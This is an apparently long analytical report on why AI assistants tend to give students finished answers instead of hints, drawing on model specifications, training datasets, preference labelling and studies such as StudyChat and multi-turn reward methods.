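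The second student adds, "I have an algebra test tomorrow." Under the constitution, Claude can reasonably infer that this student will need to solve such equations alone, which favours a guided reply. But the student asked for a solution, and may want a worked example to study before trying the others. Claude could offer a first step and let the student choose. OpenAI's Model Spec is less clear and could support either reply. Its resignation letter example is a precedent for pausing, while its instruction to help with the task in most situations favours a worked solution, perhaps followed by a similar equation for the student to try.

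The third user sends only the equation. OpenAI wants the assistant to assume that this is an average, reasonable person and to avoid trivial questions, so it should solve the equation. Under the constitution, the user has expressed no wish to improve, and the message gives little basis for inferring one. The whole-number roots suggest a textbook, but the patio has whole-number sides too. Both documents therefore lead to the complete answer here, as the completeness scores do. The assistant had no way to know if this person was a student who, on reflection, would have preferred a hint.

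### Learning modes

In July 2025, OpenAI launched Study Mode in ChatGPT, an optional setting in which the assistant guides users with questions, hints and checks of their understanding. The need for a separate mode suggests that ChatGPT didn't usually teach this way by default. Study Mode ran on custom system instructions, which are text that the model reads before the conversation, so OpenAI didn't need to retrain the model. OpenAI accepted that this would make the behaviour inconsistent, and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

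Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude for Education, its version for universities, in April 2025 and opened it to other users that August. Google said in May 2025 that it had built LearnLM, its family of models tuned for teaching, into Gemini 2.5. When Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini assistant in August, users still had to select it. This shows that a developer can train a model to teach without making teaching the default.

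If these assistants had normally guided learners, there would have been little reason to build the modes. The modes also show that the models could give hints when instructed to, so complete answers were a default rather than a limit on their abilities. They don't show whether that default came from training on ratings, from demonstrations, from a deliberate decision that most people who send an equation want it solved, or from something else. Letting users switch a mode on also fits OpenAI's principle of leaving choices to them, but students have to know about the switch and want to use it the night before a test.

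There is no public sign that OpenAI has carried out its plan. No entry in OpenAI's release notes from August 2025 to August 2026 mentions Study Mode or tutoring. This is weak evidence because the notes are short and omit some model launches, such as those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and because companies don't announce every change in training.

Some changes that OpenAI did announce point the other way. In March 2026 it presented GPT-5.4 Thinking as "delivering what you asked for with less back and forth". OpenAI was describing professional work, where that is an improvement, but a tutor needs the back and forth. Training a model to avoid it would make the model a worse tutor unless it can tell the two situations apart.

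### From the documents to the labels

Outsiders know little about how much either document determines which reply wins a comparison. In the 2024 draft of its *Large Language Model Spec*, OpenAI said it planned to use the Spec as guidelines for the researchers and labelers who create its training data. It hadn't yet used the Spec in that form, but it had based parts of it on earlier instructions for the same kind of work. The Spec and the rater guidelines therefore overlap, so agreement between them is not independent evidence of what OpenAI considers helpful.

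OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says that it trains its models to follow the Spec, that current models don't yet fully do so, and that the public version may omit some details. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the models comply. These tests can catch a tutor that gives in and solves the garden problem, but they measure the finished model and don't show how the training data was labelled.

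According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Such rankings can serve as preference pairs, with Claude as the judge. For the student with a test tomorrow, a judge working from the constitution could prefer the hint, while a rater scoring completeness would prefer the roots. Anthropic hasn't released the rankings, so outsiders can't count how many involve students or how often a hint ranks higher.

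Even a judge who applied the documents perfectly would change only some of the labels. Suppose that 2 in every 100 requests to solve an exercise mention a test or a wish to learn (an invented figure). The judge would still prefer the complete answer for at least 98 of the 100. A reward model could learn from the other two, but its training data would contain very few such requests unless the developer collected more.

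## Homework requests and finished answers in the training data

An assistant learns from demonstrations before any judge compares its replies. For students, it matters how many of those demonstrations answer something like a school exercise, and whether they guide the student or give the finished answer.

### What InstructGPT's contractors wrote

Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests in InstructGPT's comparison data into ten kinds of use. Generation, or writing something new such as an advertisement or a short story, made up 45.6%. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. None of the ten is tutoring. The demonstrations may have had a somewhat different mix of requests.

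Schoolwork could still be among the requests. The team made up realistic examples of each category, including "How do you take the derivative of the sin function?", a multiple-choice question about the shape of the earth, and a question about the moral of a short story. All three could come from a worksheet, and the team put them under question answering. The categories describe the output a user wants, so they don't show whether the user is a student.

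Contractors made up the requests for 11,295 of the 12,725 demonstrations used for training, and the other 1,430 requests came from users of OpenAI's service for developers. Contractors had to think of an arbitrary task, or one that matched the uses customers had described when they applied for access. Nobody needed the answers to these made-up requests. A contractor who makes up "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" isn't preparing for an algebra test, so whoever writes the answer has only the wording to go on and gives the roots.

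The answers to these made-up requests averaged 38 tokens (words or word fragments), with a median of 18, while answers to real users' requests averaged 88. These lengths don't show whether contractors just gave the result, because 18 tokens is enough for either the two roots or the guiding question "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?"

The format of some requests is better evidence. For these tasks, a contractor wrote an instruction followed by several questions with their answers, such as tweets labelled "Positive" or "Negative". The researchers turned each set into several training examples by hiding one answer at a time and leaving the others in the request. This helps explain why the contractors' requests averaged 437 tokens and their answers only 38. For example, the assistant might see four labelled tweets and a fifth without a label. It has only to supply the missing label,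 and asking the user a question would break the pattern.

### Conversations that end after one reply

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares its collection of ChatGPT conversations with five other open datasets. Researchers have trained assistants on all six. In the table, a turn is one request and one reply.

| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | Conversations | Average turns | Average reply, in tokens |
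|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 52,002 | 1.00 | 65 |
| Dolly | Experts | 15,011 | 1.00 | 91 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 46,283 | 2.34 | 212 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | 94,145 | 3.51 | 348 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for trying out chatbots | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 216 |
| WildChat | Users of a free ChatGPT service | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 441 |

Guiding a student through the quadratic takes at least three turns. The student sends the equation, and the assistant asks for the two numbers needed to factor it. The student replies "−2 and −3", and the assistant asks which values of x make one of the factors zero. The student replies "2 and 3", and the assistant confirms it. Alpaca and Dolly can't contain this exchange because their conversations all end after the assistant's first reply. They could contain the opening question, but an assistant trained on it would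 have no example of how to respond to the student's answer, particularly a wrong one.

The other four datasets have room for hints, though the average conversation in three of them is shorter than three turns. In WildChat, about 59% of conversations have a single turn, but 3.7% have more than ten. Counting the replies that end in a question would give more direct evidence about hints than counting turns, because a long conversation can consist of ten requests, each with a complete answer.

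School exercises fit the one-turn format with almost no editing. The worksheet provides the request and the answer key provides the reply, so "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" and "x = 2 or x = 3" together form a demonstration. A guided version takes more work because somebody has to write a hint, imagine the student's response, and reply to it. For a developer who needs thousands of mathematics examples, answer keys are much cheaper.

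### How imitation teaches the assistant to finish

Instruction tuning uses the same kind of penalty as the reward model, −ln P, but here P is the probability the assistant gave to the demonstrated answer. In an invented set of 1,000 demonstrations answering short algebra exercises, 990 give the solution and 10 give a hint. An assistant that gave hints half the time would have an average penalty of 0.69. The average is lowest, at 0.06, when the assistant gives hints 1% of the time. Instruction tuning therefore tends to reproduce the proportions in the data, and this dataset would produce the starting odds of 99 to 1 used in the earlier example.

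The assistant writes one token at a time, so the first few words of a reply often determine whether it becomes a solution or a hint. A reply that begins "Factoring gives" will almost always continue to the roots, while one that begins "Which two numbers" will probably become a hint. If no demonstration answers a "Solve" request with a question, the assistant will hardly ever begin its reply with one.

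The assistant also learns when to stop. Each demonstration ends with a special end-of-reply marker, which the assistant learns to predict along with the words. A tutor needs to stop after the first step, but if the marker always comes after the final answer, the assistant becomes unlikely to do so, even if it knows that step well.

Like a reward model, the assistant could learn to give hints only to users who mention a test, but someone first has to write training requests that mention one. A person making up an arbitrary task has little reason to say that the user has a test tomorrow.

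Many demonstrations now come from existing AI assistants. Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model, on replies from OpenAI's models in WildChat. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, did the same with 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Llama-2-7B's score on MT-Bench rose from 3.95 to 6.03.

Training one model on another's replies makes it harder to tell whether a habit came from demonstrations or ratings. Suppose OpenAI's raters in 2022 preferred solutions to hints, and ChatGPT learned to solve whatever exercise it received. An open model that imitates ChatGPT's replies would learn the same habit from those demonstrations, even if its own developers collected no comparisons. The habit would have started with OpenAI's ratings, though ChatGPT could also have learned it from contractors' demonstrations.

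### Counts of coursework in chat logs

How much this affects students depends on how often they ask for help with coursework. Several teams have sorted large numbers of real conversations by topic, but none of the counts below measures homework requests directly.

WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models through a public website and agreed to let the researchers release their conversations. Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 conversations and sorted them with a small classifier trained on GPT-4's labels. Of the first requests in English conversations, 61.9% were for creative writing or help with writing, 13.6% for analysis or explaining a decision, 6.7% for coding, 6.3% for facts and 6.1% for mathematical reasoning. Homework isn't a separate category. A student's essay would probably count as writing, a programming assignment as coding and a quadratic equation as mathematics, so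 coursework could be spread across the whole list.

Zheng and colleagues derived their categories from the data. They drew 100,000 English conversations, converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used an algorithm to sort the messages into 20 clusters. GPT-4 then summarised the 100 most typical messages in each cluster. Most of the questions concerned software and coding. The other clusters covered general knowledge, business, writing help and a significant number of unsafe topics, and there was no cluster for schoolwork.

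The researchers dropped every message shorter than 32 characters, so the clusters leave out short exercises such as "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0.", which has 22. Adding "I have an algebra test tomorrow" would have made the message long enough to keep. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the conversations may include questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models built from multiple-choice exam questions. Some people who paste exam questions into a chatbot are testing it, and a hint would not help them.

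The largest count comes from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report that about 10% of all messages ask for tutoring or teaching. They sampled one message from each of roughly 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards. A language model classified each message, using some of the preceding conversation as context, so that no person had to read it. ChatGPT's consumer plans carried about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 10% would be around 260 million.

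That share could underestimate or overestimate coursework. In the Harvard Gazette (2025), co-author David Deming explained that the team asked the model whether each message was "asking for tutoring or teaching". An adult learning to bake bread could count, while a student who pastes in an equation or wants an essay on the French Revolution might not. The sample also leaves out users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, and users on OpenAI's university plans. It therefore misses many school pupils, the people most likely to send x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as homework. But people under 26 sent nearly half of all the messages from adults, and many of them are probably students.

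Shares like these can differ widely between services. Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' count, 6.7% of WildChat conversations and most of the questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Chatterji and colleagues also cite a count in which a third of work-related conversations with Claude were about programming, and they attribute part of the difference to who uses each service. Homework may vary as much, so a developer can't assume that it makes up the same share of its training data as of another service's logs.

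Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, so their sample consists of conversations that OpenAI could use for training. If OpenAI trains on a random selection of these conversations, requests to be taught would be common in the data, and the small number of hints would have more to do with the replies than with a shortage of learners.

### Why homework looks like any other request

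A developer who wanted to give students more hints would first have to identify which users are students. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, tested how well a language model could do this. They had the model estimate how likely each of 500 conversations from five university datasets was to come from an assignment. Two of the researchers, both with teaching experience, rated about half of the conversations by hand.

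The model did worst on a practice tool from a second-year medical sciences course, where students answered past exam questions and received feedback. It flagged 72% of those conversations as related to an assignment, while the human raters found substantial signs of one in only 7%. Even if the model flagged every conversation the raters did, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. The raters saw about 50 conversations from each dataset, so the 7% is three or four conversations.

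The mistake is understandable, because a past exam question has the same wording whether a student is practising with it or handing in the answer. StudyChat, another of the five datasets, comes from a course whose students used an assistant for their graded assignments. The model gave StudyChat an average assignment score of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for the practice tool.

Homework requests can also go unrecognized, because a student who writes "how do I get the roots of x² − 5x + 6" leaves no trace of the worksheet. Kobler and colleagues looked for signs that a conversation depended on an assignment, such as numbered questions and the commands typical of worksheets. Human raters found no such signs in 81% of the conversations, and the researchers conclude that students rarely paste in homework questions and mostly put them in their own words. Their introduction, however, says that students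 often paste in assignment questions when an AI tool is part of a course. Both could be true, since four of the five datasets come from optional tools.

Even a perfect classifier couldn't tell a student from the homeowner with the patio bill if both sent only the equation. It would need earlier messages, a university account or a statement from the user. Demonstrations rarely include any of these, and single-turn datasets have no earlier messages.

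### What one assistant gave 203 students

McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025) knew that the requests in *The StudyChat Dataset* were coursework because they built a copy of ChatGPT's interface for an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They ran it in autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 295 third- and fourth-year students enrolled, 203 agreed to share their conversations, which contain 16,851 messages about seven programming assignments.

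The assistant was GPT-4o-mini, which the free version of ChatGPT used at the time, and its only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." McNichols and colleagues chose this wording, which doesn't discourage requests for answers, because they wanted students to stay on the platform and use it as they would any consumer chatbot. They also told students that they could use the assistant without restrictions and that how they used it wouldn't affect their grades.

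Students asked for more than finished work. A language model labelled about 31% of the messages as conceptual questions (for instance, about a Python library), 26% as requests to write something (usually code), and 17% as questions about the assignment or the conversation. In another 18%, the student supplied context, such as an error message.

Kobler and colleagues describe the same course much less favourably. They classified 92.0% of a sample of 100 StudyChat conversations as answer-seeking, compared with 66.5% for the four tools designed to guide students. McNichols and colleagues sorted messages by subject and purpose, while Kobler and colleagues looked at whether students explored an idea or wanted a result. "How do I merge two tables in pandas?" is therefore a conceptual question in the first scheme and could easily be answer-seeking in the second.

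In August 2026, Lee and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST studied the assistant's replies. They defined five levels of assistance and had GPT-4o-mini assign one to each reply, based on the student's message and the conversation before it. The table applies their definitions to the quadratic.

| Level | What the reply does | The same level for x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
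| 0, Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | "I can't do your homework." | 322 | 2.2% |
| 1, Prompting | Asks the student to think or try first, without pointing to a solution | "What have you tried so far?" | 288 | 2.0% |
| 2, Hinting | Points to a relevant idea or the place of an error | "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" | 43 | 0.3% |
| 3, Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | A general account of factoring | 5,899 | 40.3% |
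| 4, Solving | Gives a complete solution that the student can use directly | "x = 2 or x = 3" | 8,085 | 55.2% |

Guided replies, levels 1 and 2, make up 331 of the 14,637 replies, or about one in 44. Lee and colleagues left out the last reply of every conversation because they needed to see what the student did next. If students tended to leave once they had a working solution, the true share of solutions is a little higher.

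Whether an explanation finishes the task depends on the request. It is a complete answer for a student who asks what cross-validation is, but it leaves most of the work to a student who asks for code that performs cross-validation. The headline figure of over 95% at the top two levels combines these cases. Requests to write something are clearer evidence, because the student wants a product and the assistant could withhold part of it. The assistant supplied a complete solution to 80% of these requests, and only 3% of its replies fell into the lowest three levels.

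The students' requests explain some of this, since an assistant that writes code when asked is doing what its users want. But they can't explain all of it, because the average level was 3.34 even when students only asked the assistant to check their work, and a hint about where the error lies would be a natural response to that request.

Lee and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 replies that two of them had labelled by hand. The two agreed on 95% of the replies, but the classifier matched their final labels on only 75.3% of a held-out half of the sample. Most of its errors were solutions that it labelled as explanations. Of the 166 replies it called explanations, the labellers judged 57 to be solutions, and of the 125 it called solutions, they judged 9 to be explanations. If those rates held for all replies, about 65% would be solutions instead of 55%. This correction is rough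 because the sample deliberately included extra replies of the rare kinds.

The figures for hints and prompts are even less reliable. Despite the extra sampling, the humans found only two hints and no prompts among the 300 replies. The classifier labelled three replies as prompts, and the humans disagreed with all three labels. Some of the 288 prompts in the table may therefore be something else, such as an assistant asking which file the student means. The same model also wrote the replies and classified them, although the human labels would have revealed a strong bias in its favour.

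All the replies in StudyChat come from one course and one small 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini, which was given a one-line instruction. ChatGPT runs on longer instructions that OpenAI keeps updating, and newer models may behave differently. StudyChat also doesn't show which stage of GPT-4o-mini's training made solutions so common.

After an explanation, students' next message was most often a conceptual question (40.5%), and after a solution it was most often another writing request (29.7%). Much of this difference disappears when the analysis compares similar requests, so it may not mean that explanations make students curious and solutions make them ask for more solutions. Among students who had just asked the assistant to write something, 47.2% made another writing request after an explanation and 48.0% after a solution, so most of them were probably continuing what they were doing. These students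 did supply context next more often after a solution (16.4%) than after an explanation (7.3%), perhaps because they had run the assistant's code and were pasting in the errors.

Students took the course's three exams without the assistant, so their exam scores are a fairer measure of what they knew than their assignment scores, which averaged about 95%. Lee and colleagues first predicted each exam score from a student's earlier results and the kinds of messages the student had sent, then added the average level of help the student had received. This raised the share of the variation in scores that the model explained from 12.3% to 14.3% for the first exam, from 30.3% to 31.4% for the second and from 24.0% to 25.0% for the third, but none of these gains was statistically significant. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the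 third.

Other analyses of StudyChat are no more conclusive. McNichols and colleagues write that students who asked conceptual questions or wanted help with code tended to do better, and they list 20 statistically significant links between types of message and scores. But their 36 regressions tested up to 702 links, and chance alone would produce about 20 significant results in 400 tests. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a reanalysis by Rinja and colleagues, in which a larger share of explanations from the assistant was associated with higher grades and a larger share of pasted assignment text with lower ones. Their broader model, which combined students' ways of seeking help with the assistant's roles, found no significant predictors of grades.

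The exam results are also a poor test of whether hints would have helped more. The average student in Lee and colleagues' data received 72 replies, and only one or two were guided, so no group of students had received mostly hints and could be compared with the rest.

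## Why a question or hint scores lower when one reply is rated alone

If a developer did collect many demonstrations with hints, the assistant would write some guided replies, and raters would compare them with complete answers. According to a common argument, the guided replies would tend to lose even if they taught better, because raters judge them before any difference in learning can be seen.

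A complete answer is most useful as soon as it arrives, since the user reads x = 2 and x = 3 and has the roots. A guided reply helps only after the student responds, finds −2 and −3, works out the roots and perhaps remembers the method in a test. In single-reply rating, the rater picks the better reply before any of this happens, so the label leaves out the main benefit of the guided reply.

### A worked example

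The numbers here are invented. Suppose the complete answer is worth 1.0 to a student now and leads to a score of 0.4 on a later test without help. The guided reply is worth 0.3 now and leads to 0.7 on the test. If the later test counts w times as much as the present, the totals are

complete answer: 1.0 + 0.4w

guided reply: 0.3 + 0.7w

The guided reply wins only if 0.3w is more than 0.7, which means that w must be more than 7/3, or about 2.33.

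A rater who considers only the reply in front of them sets w to 0, and the complete answer scores 0.7 higher than the guided reply. Suppose these totals served as rewards and β, which limits drift from the starting model, were 0.1. Training would then multiply the odds of giving the complete answer rather than the guided reply by e⁷, or about 1,100. With w at 3, the guided reply scores 2.4 and the complete answer 2.2. At the same β, an assistant that started with even odds would give the guided reply 88% of the time after training.

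With w at 1, the complete answer still scores higher, 1.4 to 1.0. Even if the rater sees what happens later, the complete answer loses only if someone decides that the test matters more than twice as much as having the roots tonight. A teacher would probably agree, but a student with a deadline might not.

The rater also doesn't know who is asking. If half of the people who send the equation are learners, and the later test doesn't matter to the others, the test has to count 4.7 times as much as the immediate result before the guided reply is better on average.

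### Labels from one turn later

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that assistants seldom ask clarifying questions because raters see only the conversation so far. A rater can't easily tell what a question would lead to, and may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant. Their paper, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore changed the point at which replies are labelled.

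They used questions that people had typed into Google, each with answers from one or more annotators. Annotators sometimes read a question differently, since "football" can mean two different sports, and then their answers differ. Zhang and colleagues treated each answer as a simulated user who wanted that answer, and labelled the replies in four steps:

1. The assistant writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
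2. A language model plays each user. It sees the request, the clarifying question and the answer this user expects, and writes the user's response.
3. The assistant gives its final answer to each user.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who receive exactly the answer they expected. The direct answer gets its score without the extra turn.

Suppose two users expect different answers to the same request. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores 0.5, while a clarifying question that leads both to their answers scores 1. If both expect the same answer and the assistant knows it, the question and the direct answer both score 1. The direct answer wins ties so that the assistant doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

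Zhang and colleagues trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
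| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by what users got a turn later | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, with replies ranked a turn later | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels from one turn later outperformed the single-reply reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The reward model was trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, yet for Llama 3 and Gemma it did about as well as imitation alone.

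Both methods in this comparison ranked clarifying questions against each other, not against answers. The result shows that single-reply scores are poor at picking out useful questions, but it doesn't settle whether single-reply raters prefer answers to questions, which was the suspicion that prompted the comparison.

Only the systems in the last row could choose whether to ask a question or answer directly. With Llama 2, the system asked a question 56% of the time and beat the one that always answered, but it did much worse than the one that always asked. It was better than chance at recognising when a direct answer would do (61.9% against 55.4%), but barely better than chance at matching people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%).

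Asking also helped on questions with only one accepted answer, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models find correct answers in general. The score may also have risen because the simulated users already knew the answer. The researchers threw out any response that contained it, but the remaining responses could still contain clues. Someone who types a question into Google, or a student who can't factor the equation, doesn't know the answer and so can't give such clues.

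### Three reasons to ask a question

Everyone who sends "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" expects the same two roots. An assistant that can solve the equation scores 1 with a direct answer, so a question can at most tie, and ties go to the direct answer. Under these look-ahead labels, "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" would therefore always lose, however much the student learned from it.

The method works for clarifying questions because the user knows something the assistant needs. Tutors ask questions for other reasons too.

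| Purpose of the question | Example | Who knows the answer | What the question achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| To clarify the request | "Is this for a class, or do you just need the roots?" | The user | The assistant learns what to provide |
| To diagnose the learner | "How far did you get?" | The learner, at least in part | The assistant learns which help would fit |
| To make the learner think | "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" | The assistant | The learner practises the step |

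A film recommender's questions are a clear example of clarifying questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with written profiles of what film viewers like. They deleted the facts in each profile one at a time and trained a model to ask questions that would recover them, moving from general preferences such as genre to particular directors. A good question can recover each fact because it was in the profile to begin with, but a student who hasn't learned to factor has no such answer for the assistant to recover.

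Suppose a student writes, "I got x = −2 and x = −3. What went wrong?" The assistant can ask a diagnostic question, such as how the student went from the factors to the roots, or explain that x − 2 = 0 gives x = 2. Asking could earn a higher score if the score depends on whether the student solves the next equation, but not if it depends on whether the correct roots appear in the conversation.

A question's purpose isn't always clear from its wording. A tutor who asks for the two numbers may want the student to practise factoring or to find out whether the student can factor at all.

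### Rewards for whole conversations

*CollabLLM*, from researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, extends the look-ahead to several turns. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation after each candidate reply, and the reply's reward is the average score of these simulated conversations. Each conversation's score combines a task score (such as whether the final solution matches a reference) with a model judge's rating of interactivity, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

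One of the examples shows how the timing of a score can reverse a preference. A user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply first asks what the user needs. A judge scoring helpfulness preferred the code, which looked more complete. Both replies scored zero when rated immediately for correctness, because the code was wrong and the other reply contained no code. After two or three simulated turns, the question earned a much higher reward.

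The researchers picked this single case, and a model judged it. Their overall results are also positive. Their best version of Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct solution on 16.5% of 200 hard mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original prompted to ask more questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and the work took 10.4% less time. One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", but the researchers measured the documents and the writers' experience, not what the writers learned.

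For the quadratic, the complete answer gets the full task score after one turn. A guided conversation takes about three turns and more text to reach the same roots, and it never reaches them if the student gives up. The task score is the same whether the student or the assistant finds the roots. The interactivity score could still put the hint ahead, but a chatty reply that gave the solution and asked whether the user had more questions might also score well on interactivity.

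Several teams proposed other multi-turn rewards in 2026, but these don't measure learning either. The assistant in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) learns to maximise the average rating across the turns of a conversation. If a student rates a hint 0.3 and the confirmation that follows it 1.0, the average is 0.65, which is below the 1.0 that a complete answer gets in a single turn. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains on task rewards from conversations with a simulated user.

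Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, point out that a single reward at the end of a conversation gives the same credit to a good question, a mistake and the later repair. They add credit based on the user's next message. A tutor trained this way could gain credit for a hint if the student replies "−2 and −3", but lose it if the student replies "just tell me", even if that student then works out the roots. To credit a question for making the learner think, a reward has to measure what the learner can do afterwards. Researchers who train tutors on student outcomes try to do this.

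All these methods also depend on how realistic the simulated user is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model in conversations of up to five turns, with the same judges and rewards, and changed only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people, the copy trained with a language model playing the user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, which is about chance. The copy trained with a simulator tuned on real users' messages from WildChat won 58.1%. They attribute the difference to the role-playing models being too cooperative and predictable. For example, a simulated student who always answers "−2 and −3" would make any hint look good.

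Making the simulated user less forthcoming doesn't necessarily solve this. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varied how much of the user's reply reached the assistant. An assistant trained on the reduced replies served less forthcoming users no better than one trained on the full replies.

### What preference training does to questions

The timing argument predicts that assistants will ask fewer questions after training on single-reply labels. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studied this by counting "grounding acts", which people use in conversation to make sure they understand each other. The acts it counted were clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

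The researchers first took human conversations from emotional support, persuasion and English lessons, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message from the same context. In the lessons, 3.8% of the teachers' messages were clarifying questions, compared with 0.6% of the model's. Follow-up questions were about equally common, at 12.0% and 11.6%, although the model seldom asked them at the same points as the teachers. A question that makes a student practise would probably count as a follow-up, so these figures don't show that the model asked too few practice questions.

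The researchers then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it on the emotional-support conversations at ten points in each training stage. Instruction tuning did not measurably change how closely the model's use of grounding acts matched the human supporters' use. Preference training on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored single replies, made the match steadily worse for all three acts.

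The effect on how often the model asked questions was less consistent. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and clarifying questions stayed below 1%. A second family of models used fewer grounding acts on average after training on human preferences, by 7% or 12% depending on the method.

The labels in UltraFeedback show a similar pattern, with questions in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones. The count includes every kind of question, even a polite "Would you like more examples?", and the rejected replies could have been worse in other ways. These results fit the timing argument, but they could also reflect the judges' tastes. No model in the experiment was trained on labels given after the rater saw the user's response.

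Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Assistants asked for clarification in about 2% of their messages, and 45% of their messages gave more than the user had reasonably requested. Users clarified three times as often as assistants, but the two have different roles. In a comparison dataset, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages.

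The same team built a test from 1,740 WildChat requests, some of which called for a question from the assistant. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of those that needed one. Newer models may do better.

### Earlier turns and imagined ones

The timing argument still applies to the many raters who see earlier turns, as Anthropic's crowdworkers and Wang and colleagues' raters did, because they can't see what will happen after the reply they are judging. But earlier turns can raise a hint's rating. If the student has already found −2 and −3 after a hint, the rater has evidence that hints work for this student.

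Suh and colleagues tested how much this matters by training another copy of their model one reply at a time, using real conversations as context and the same judges. They argue that such training gives an assistant no reason to do things that help only later, such as asking for information. Even so, this copy beat every copy that had practised with a role-playing user. It also tied with the copy that had practised with the realistic simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. The test asks for one reply to a given conversation, so it suits single-reply training.

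In whole simulated conversations, the copy trained with the realistic simulator was ahead by only 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. So rating one reply at a time did little harm for a small model handling general requests. The harm could be greater in tutoring, where most of the benefit comes after the reply, but Suh and colleagues didn't test that.

The other objection, that raters can imagine the next turn, is harder to answer. Even when rating a single reply, a rater who correctly predicts that the student will find −2 and −3 can include that benefit in the label, and the reward model can then learn it.

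The closest evidence on how well people predict a student's next step comes from models. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict, from a request alone, whether the user's next message would build on the assistant's reply, clear something up or correct it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51 and a model trained for the task scored 0.61. A human rater has an easier job because the rater also sees the reply.

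A rater given a perfect prediction of the user's next message still would not know how the user will do on tomorrow's test. The rater would also have to guess whether the user is a learner and decide how much the test counts, and the published guidelines help with neither. A developer could settle both without simulating any conversation by telling raters to assume that the user will have to solve the next equation alone and to judge whether the reply prepares them to do so.

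## What raters actually choose in preference datasets

Developers write guidelines to steer raters, but only the recorded choices show whether raters pick the complete answer. Even then, a rater may have picked it because it was the only correct reply of the two, or just because it was longer. Five possible replies to "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" show how completeness differs from correctness and length.

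| Reply | Free of errors | Long | Finishes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x = 2 or x = 3" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The factoring, both roots and a check of each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "x = −2 or x = −3" | No | No | Yes |
| "Which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to −5?" | Yes | No | No |
| Half a page on factoring that ends with the same question | Yes | Yes | No |

A rater who prefers the correct roots to the wrong ones, −2 and −3, cares about correctness. A rater who prefers the bare roots to the short question cares about completion, since both replies are short and neither contains an error. If the rater prefers the worked solution to the short question, we can't tell whether the reason was the roots or the extra text. Pairs in real datasets usually differ in several ways at once.

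### What goes with a high helpfulness score

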